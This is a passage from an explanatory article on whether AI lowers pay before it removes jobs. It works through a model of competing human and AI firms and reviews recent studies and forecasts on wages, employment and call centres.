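| Pay settles at the cost of the computing | Pay in jobs AI can do approaches the cost of an AI hour, then keeps its buying power | AI could not yet do most whole jobs |
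| Pay falls below subsistence | Housing, food and power become more expensive in hours of work as AI hours get cheaper | Power cost more to generate in many regions, mainly because of gas |
| Buyers pay extra for human work | People pay a growing premium for human service even when machines are as good | Few machine services were good enough to compare |

One way to compare the first three views is to ask how much an AI hour would buy. Someone paid the AI rate of $1.30 an hour for 160 hours a month would earn $208. If her rent, food and power cost $1,500 a month, her pay would cover them only if the AI rate rose to about seven times that level or her living costs fell by 86%.

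## Whether pay falls before jobs disappear

When a machine can do someone's job, she may lose the job or keep it at lower pay. She can keep working if she accepts no more than the machine would cost, but she will stop once she could get more some other way. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models both outcomes in an economy where people and AI systems form competing firms.

In the model, every worker, human or AI, has two kinds of ability. Competence, or skill at tasks such as coding and writing, raises each worker's output. Coordination, or skill at working with others, determines how large a firm can usefully grow.

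### Fourteen workers and their firms

Their example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers the reverse. Coordinators score only 1 at both, but their coordination score is 0.97, against 0.75 for everyone else. A firm's competence, L, is the harmonic mean of its average scores at the two tasks, which penalises a weak spot. It is 1.8 for a team of coders and 5 for a team with equal numbers of coders and writers. In a firm of m workers with average coordination c, each worker produces

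L × e^(1.75m / (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

The middle term is the gain from dividing the work, which is large at first and then levels off. The last term is the loss from meetings, handovers and misunderstandings, which keeps growing with the firm while c is below 1. Output per worker is highest when the firm has 1.75/(1 − c) − 1 members. That is 6 when c is 0.75, 34 when it is 0.95 and 174 when it is 0.99. Once c reaches 1, a bigger firm always produces more per worker.

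Pay is measured in multiples of the cost of running one copy of an AI. Without AI, the firms' product sells for 0.30 a unit. Six coders alone would form one firm, make 5 units each and earn 1.49 each. When the writers join them, two mixed firms make 13.8 units and pay 4.13 per worker, although nobody's skills have improved. A coordinator would earn 0.70 working alone but earns 2.41 in a firm, because she makes the other six workers more productive.

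Firms can sell in a large market or in a small one that takes at most 200 units. Anyone who stays out of the firms gets 0.25. Imas and colleagues then add AI of four kinds:

| AI's abilities | Task skill | Coordination | Specialist's pay | Coordinator's pay | People with jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
| Human average | 1.69 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
| Superhuman at tasks | 12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |
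| Superhuman at coordination | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | About 13 |
| Threshold of superintelligence | 12 | 1.05 | 0.27 | No job | 12 |

In the second row, AI is no better than an average person working alone. The best AI firm has seven copies, each producing 4.9 units, far less than a member of a mixed human team. But owners can add as many of these firms as they like, so competition lowers the price of output from 0.30 to 0.20. Specialists keep their jobs and produce as much as before, but their pay falls by 30% because their output sells for less.

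When AI becomes superhuman at tasks, each copy makes 35 units and the price drops below 0.03. Specialists withdraw to the small market. Coordinators now earn more than specialists because they can raise the output of AI copies that are very capable but still work together no better than people do.

At the threshold of superintelligence, that advantage is gone too, and the coordinators lose their jobs. A single giant AI firm serves the large market, since its cost per unit keeps falling as it grows. The small market is too small for an AI firm to grow in this way, so two teams of six specialists still supply 165 of the 187 units sold there. Fewer than four copies of the AI could supply that whole market, and the twelve specialists have work only because each costs about a quarter as much as one copy.

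These falls in pay are less drastic than they look if the other things people buy get cheaper at the same pace. A specialist paid 4.15 could buy 13.8 units of what she makes at 0.30 each. When her pay falls to 0.39 and the price to 0.028, she can still buy about as many. But if her rent stays at 1, her pay goes from about four times her rent to less than half of it.

### When pay cannot fall any further

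In the first four rows of the table, workers keep their jobs by accepting whatever the market pays, down to 0.25. Imas and colleagues then raise the amount people get outside the firms from 0.25 to 1, so nobody will work for 0.39 any more. This outside amount might stand for state benefits, savings or a job in an industry that AI hasn't reached.

Suppose AI's task skill is 4 and its coordination slowly improves from 0.80. At first each copy makes about 12 units, and specialists, who make 13.8, earn 1.14. As the copies improve, the specialists' pay falls towards 1. When AI's coordination reaches 0.852, a copy also makes 13.8 units and costs the same as a specialist. After that, every human team is more expensive than an AI team, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once.

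If pay could have fallen as low as 0.25, the same improvement would have been barely noticeable. With AI's coordination at 0.86, the specialists would have earned about 0.98 and kept working.

Jobs can also disappear gradually. If AI's coordination is 0.96, specialists and AI work together in one mixed firm. The specialists are better at the tasks than the AI, but they make the firm harder to coordinate. As AI's task skill rises from 3 to 3.3, the firm cuts the number of specialists from 4.6 to zero (the model allows fractions of a worker). Their pay stays at 1 the whole time, so they couldn't predict the job losses from their pay.

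A minimum wage of 1 would also stop pay from falling, but workers who can get only 0.25 elsewhere would lose three-quarters of their income when the firm lets them go, while those who can get 1 would lose nothing. In practice people's alternatives differ, so the number of jobs would probably fall from twelve to none steeply but not all at once. Those with the best alternatives would leave first.

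### What the two models assume

Imas and colleagues emphasise that their results follow from assumptions and are not forecasts. They call their formula for output a little "ad hoc", and they expect regulation, competition between AI suppliers and limited capacity to prevent a single firm from taking over a real market. They describe only the threshold of superintelligence, not what happens to human jobs if AI keeps improving. In their figures, the specialists have only a small margin, since another 7% drop in the small market's price would cut specialist pay from 0.27 to 0.25.

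Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, reach a similar result for some workers and the opposite for others. They divide workers into three groups according to their relation to AI:

- People whose work AI can do, such as translators and customer service staff, see their pay fall along with the price of AI. They keep working, but they move to tasks AI doesn't do, including helping to build it.
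- Doctors, teachers and others who only use AI see their pay rise in step with the whole economy.
- Engineers and researchers who build AI see their pay rise faster than the economy, because other industries have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

The pay gap between the first group and the third depends only on how productive AI is, so training more engineers wouldn't narrow it. Jackson and Kanik show that, because total output grows, a tax on the AI builders could compensate the workers AI replaces and leave everyone better off than before.

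All of this depends on AI needing people to build it. A superintelligence would be better at AI research and medicine than the people in the second and third groups, so those workers would be in the first group's position. There would then be no well-paid workers to tax, so the money would have to come from the owners of AI.

### Pay and jobs since ChatGPT

Researchers disagree about whether pay or jobs changed first in the early years of generative AI. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) finds that pay did. It ranks American occupations in information, finance, professional services and similar industries by the share of their work that language models could do or speed up. By 2025, hourly pay in occupations near the top of that ranking (the 90th percentile) had fallen 4.9% relative to those near the bottom (the 10th), with no detectable change in employment.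 By 2026, the relative fall was 8.7% for advertised pay and 10.8% for starting pay. The effect was largest for junior staff, whatever their age, and too small to distinguish from chance for senior staff.

Workers in the exposed occupations also became 29% less likely to move straight from one employer to another, a drop of nearly 3 percentage points. They were no more likely to end up out of work for a long time. Azar and colleagues conclude that these workers had fewer good offers elsewhere, which lets an employer pay less without losing staff.

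*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds that jobs have fallen before pay. It uses payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the rest grew by 10%. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. This is mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Older workers show no comparable gap, and base pay has followed much the same path in exposed and unexposed occupations.

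The two studies differ most directly on starting pay, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no obvious link with AI for young workers. Differences in the data may explain part of this. Azar and colleagues use starting pay partly estimated by the data firm Revelio Labs from job advertisements, salary websites and visa applications. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payroll records, which show actual pay but leave out bonuses, and their sample contains few small firms. However, the 4.9% figure comes from a government survey, so estimated salaries can't explain the whole disagreement.

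Neither study proves that AI is the cause. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks from 18% to 9%. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, also found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in occupations where people use AI heavily, with no detectable effect on employment. It estimates that this cost 5.8 million workers $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each. *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (Axios, 2026) notes that the rush to build data centres has raised the pay of electricians and construction workers, who use AI little, so some of the gap may come from their gains. Only 11 occupations counted as highly exposed to AI,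 so the steepest decline Apollo reports, 24% for service workers, must rest on very few of them.

British data suggest another reason for caution. TechRound reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, compared 412 occupations and found that pay had grown more slowly since 2019 in those exposed to AI. That was three years before ChatGPT, so something other than AI must have started the gap. The think tank's *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?* reports that employment rose by 5% to 10% in the exposed occupations, contrary to what people feared, and fell by 2% to 4% in the least exposed, such as bricklaying and street cleaning.

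Average pay can also rise when the lowest-paid workers leave. King's College London (2025) describes a study in which British firms with highly exposed staff cut employment by 4.5%, almost entirely in junior posts, and average pay in those firms rose by more than £1,300. If a firm has ten juniors on £30,000 and ten seniors on £60,000, and two juniors leave and aren't replaced, average pay rises from £45,000 to £46,667 without anyone getting a raise.

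AI could lower pay in an occupation even while the number of jobs grows. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) argue in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* that AI reduces the expertise a job requires, so more people can apply. If anyone with a month's training can do bookkeeping with AI, an experienced bookkeeper competes with many more people. Her pay then depends on whether AI raises the value of the work enough to offset the added competition.

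These losses may already be reducing the pay advantage of a degree. Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) quotes another paper by Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, which links about 28% of the fall in American graduates' pay advantage between 2022 and 2026 to slower wage growth in occupations exposed to AI. They do not claim that AI caused it, and the post's author doubts that it did.

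### Call centres

Answering customers' questions is one of the jobs chatbots do best, so call centres should be among the first places to lose jobs. Major American companies have cut thousands of customer support jobs at home, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*.

The Philippines is one of the largest suppliers of call centre services, and its employment in the industry nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million. About two-thirds of that period came before ChatGPT's release, so the total doesn't show how fast the industry has grown since.

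Companies may be moving some of the work abroad, and AI might encourage this (Fortune, 2026). When eBay began translating listings automatically, its sellers' international exports rose by 17.5%, and the economist Emma Harrington thinks AI could similarly make it easier to hire people across language barriers. Others argue that AI's weaknesses will keep call centres in business. A superintelligence would not have those weaknesses, and it would also remove the reason to hire people abroad.

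American telephone operators are an earlier example of people losing such work. In the June conversation with Patel, Imas said that automatic exchanges replaced them over about 20 years, from 1920 to 1940, and that the operators found other work, but at lower pay and often with too few hours. In employment statistics, someone who makes such a move is employed both before and after. Total employment can therefore stay steady while a great many jobs disappear, and the loss appears as lower pay.

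### Why average pay could still rise

All these studies compare some workers with others, so their findings don't rule out that pay can fall in exposed occupations while the national average rises. Autor and Kausik estimate that when automation lowered the American labour share by 1%, for instance from 60% to 59.4%, the average wage rose by 2.4%. For that to happen, output per worker had to rise by about 3.4%.

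They also prove that, in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labour share at which wages are highest depends only on the amount of capital per worker. Automation raises the average wage when the labour share is above that level and lowers it when the share is below. All their data are from before ChatGPT.

The estimate also assumes that employers compete for staff. If Azar and colleagues are right that employers have gained power over workers in exposed occupations, extra output may not make up for some of the recent fall in pay.

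### What economists expect

Imas told Patel that Andrey Fradkin, Brian Jabarian and Andrew Koh had just examined economists' predictions about the labour market and found enormous disagreement in every direction. The three recommend prediction markets, which combine many people's judgements, and Imas agrees.

RFBerlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?*, one of the more optimistic projections, estimates that language models will raise total real income by about 8.7% and raise real wages in every occupation, with some of the largest gains for people who didn't finish school. It also projects sizable shifts in employment between occupations, with the share of scientific technicians falling by about 2.5% and the share of mechanics and transport workers rising by almost 1.5%. These results assume that people can change occupations fairly easily.

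An economy growing by 3% a year takes roughly three years to gain 8.7%. Binder's automated economy, doubling every year, would take about six weeks. Jones and Tonetti project much slower growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 in their slow scenario and nearly 10% by 2040 in their fast one.

Benzell and Fradkin put the chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI at 70% and 80% respectively, while Barnett gives a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence by 2045. Azar and colleagues quote a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level office jobs. That is far more than any fall in employment so far, even among young workers.

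Much of this disagreement comes from assuming different technologies. RFBerlin's estimate is for language models, while Binder and Barnett assume machines that can do everything. The two long-run forecasts of pay are harder to reconcile, because both concern an economy with AGI. They differ partly because they cover different dates, and pay could collapse by 2045 and recover by the next century.

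Whether pay or jobs fall first could also affect what governments do. Imas pointed out that a quick rise in unemployment of even 2 or 3 percentage points would count as a national emergency, and governments showed during the pandemic that they can spend fast in an emergency. If people instead drift into worse-paid jobs over many years, no single moment may ever force anyone to act. He regards this slow "drip" as one of the worst outcomes politically. Patel wondered whether workers might therefore be better off if AI took over jobs faster. Trammell thought that if AI replaced many people, it would probably also make the economy much richer, unless it was only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaced.

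### Why partial automation is a poor guide

Even perfect data on the past four years would reveal little about an economy in which machines could do every job, partly because pay can rise and then fall as automation spreads. In the Korinek and Suh example, wages rise while machines take over most tasks and collapse when few are left for people. Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, find a similar reversal within jobs. When AI takes over a task, the worker's other tasks matter more. In their estimates, workers with moderate exposure to AI gain on average, and those with high exposure lose. Someone who looked only at moderately exposed workers would expect more AI to raise pay.

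Workers today can also move to jobs that AI can't do, which holds up both employment and pay. Researchers can compare workers in those jobs with workers who are exposed to AI. Under full automation, there would be no such jobs to move to or use as a comparison, so we can't use a 4.9% gap between more and less exposed occupations to predict what would happen if every occupation were exposed.

No industry yet runs without people from beginning to end. Trammell's example is American computers and electronics, where final assembly uses many machines, but people helped to make the machines, the parts and the materials. Across the whole supply chain, labour still receives about half the value, and that share has been very stable. He expects that when people disappear from an entire chain, the change will be of a kind that no existing statistics can show.

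Pay may be slow to react as well. Employers rarely cut current employees' wages, so an early effect may appear only in hiring, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest. In the example of the fourteen workers, employment figures would have been reassuring until the last twelve specialists lost their jobs.

The ability to coordinate caused that collapse, and hardly any test of AI measures it. Imas and colleagues suggest giving a task to growing numbers of identical copies of an AI, each with the same computing power, and recording how much more work they do. They cite estimates by Ord in which ten times as many agents did only three to five times as much work. In their model, a giant AI firm becomes possible when ten times as many agents can do more than ten times as much work.
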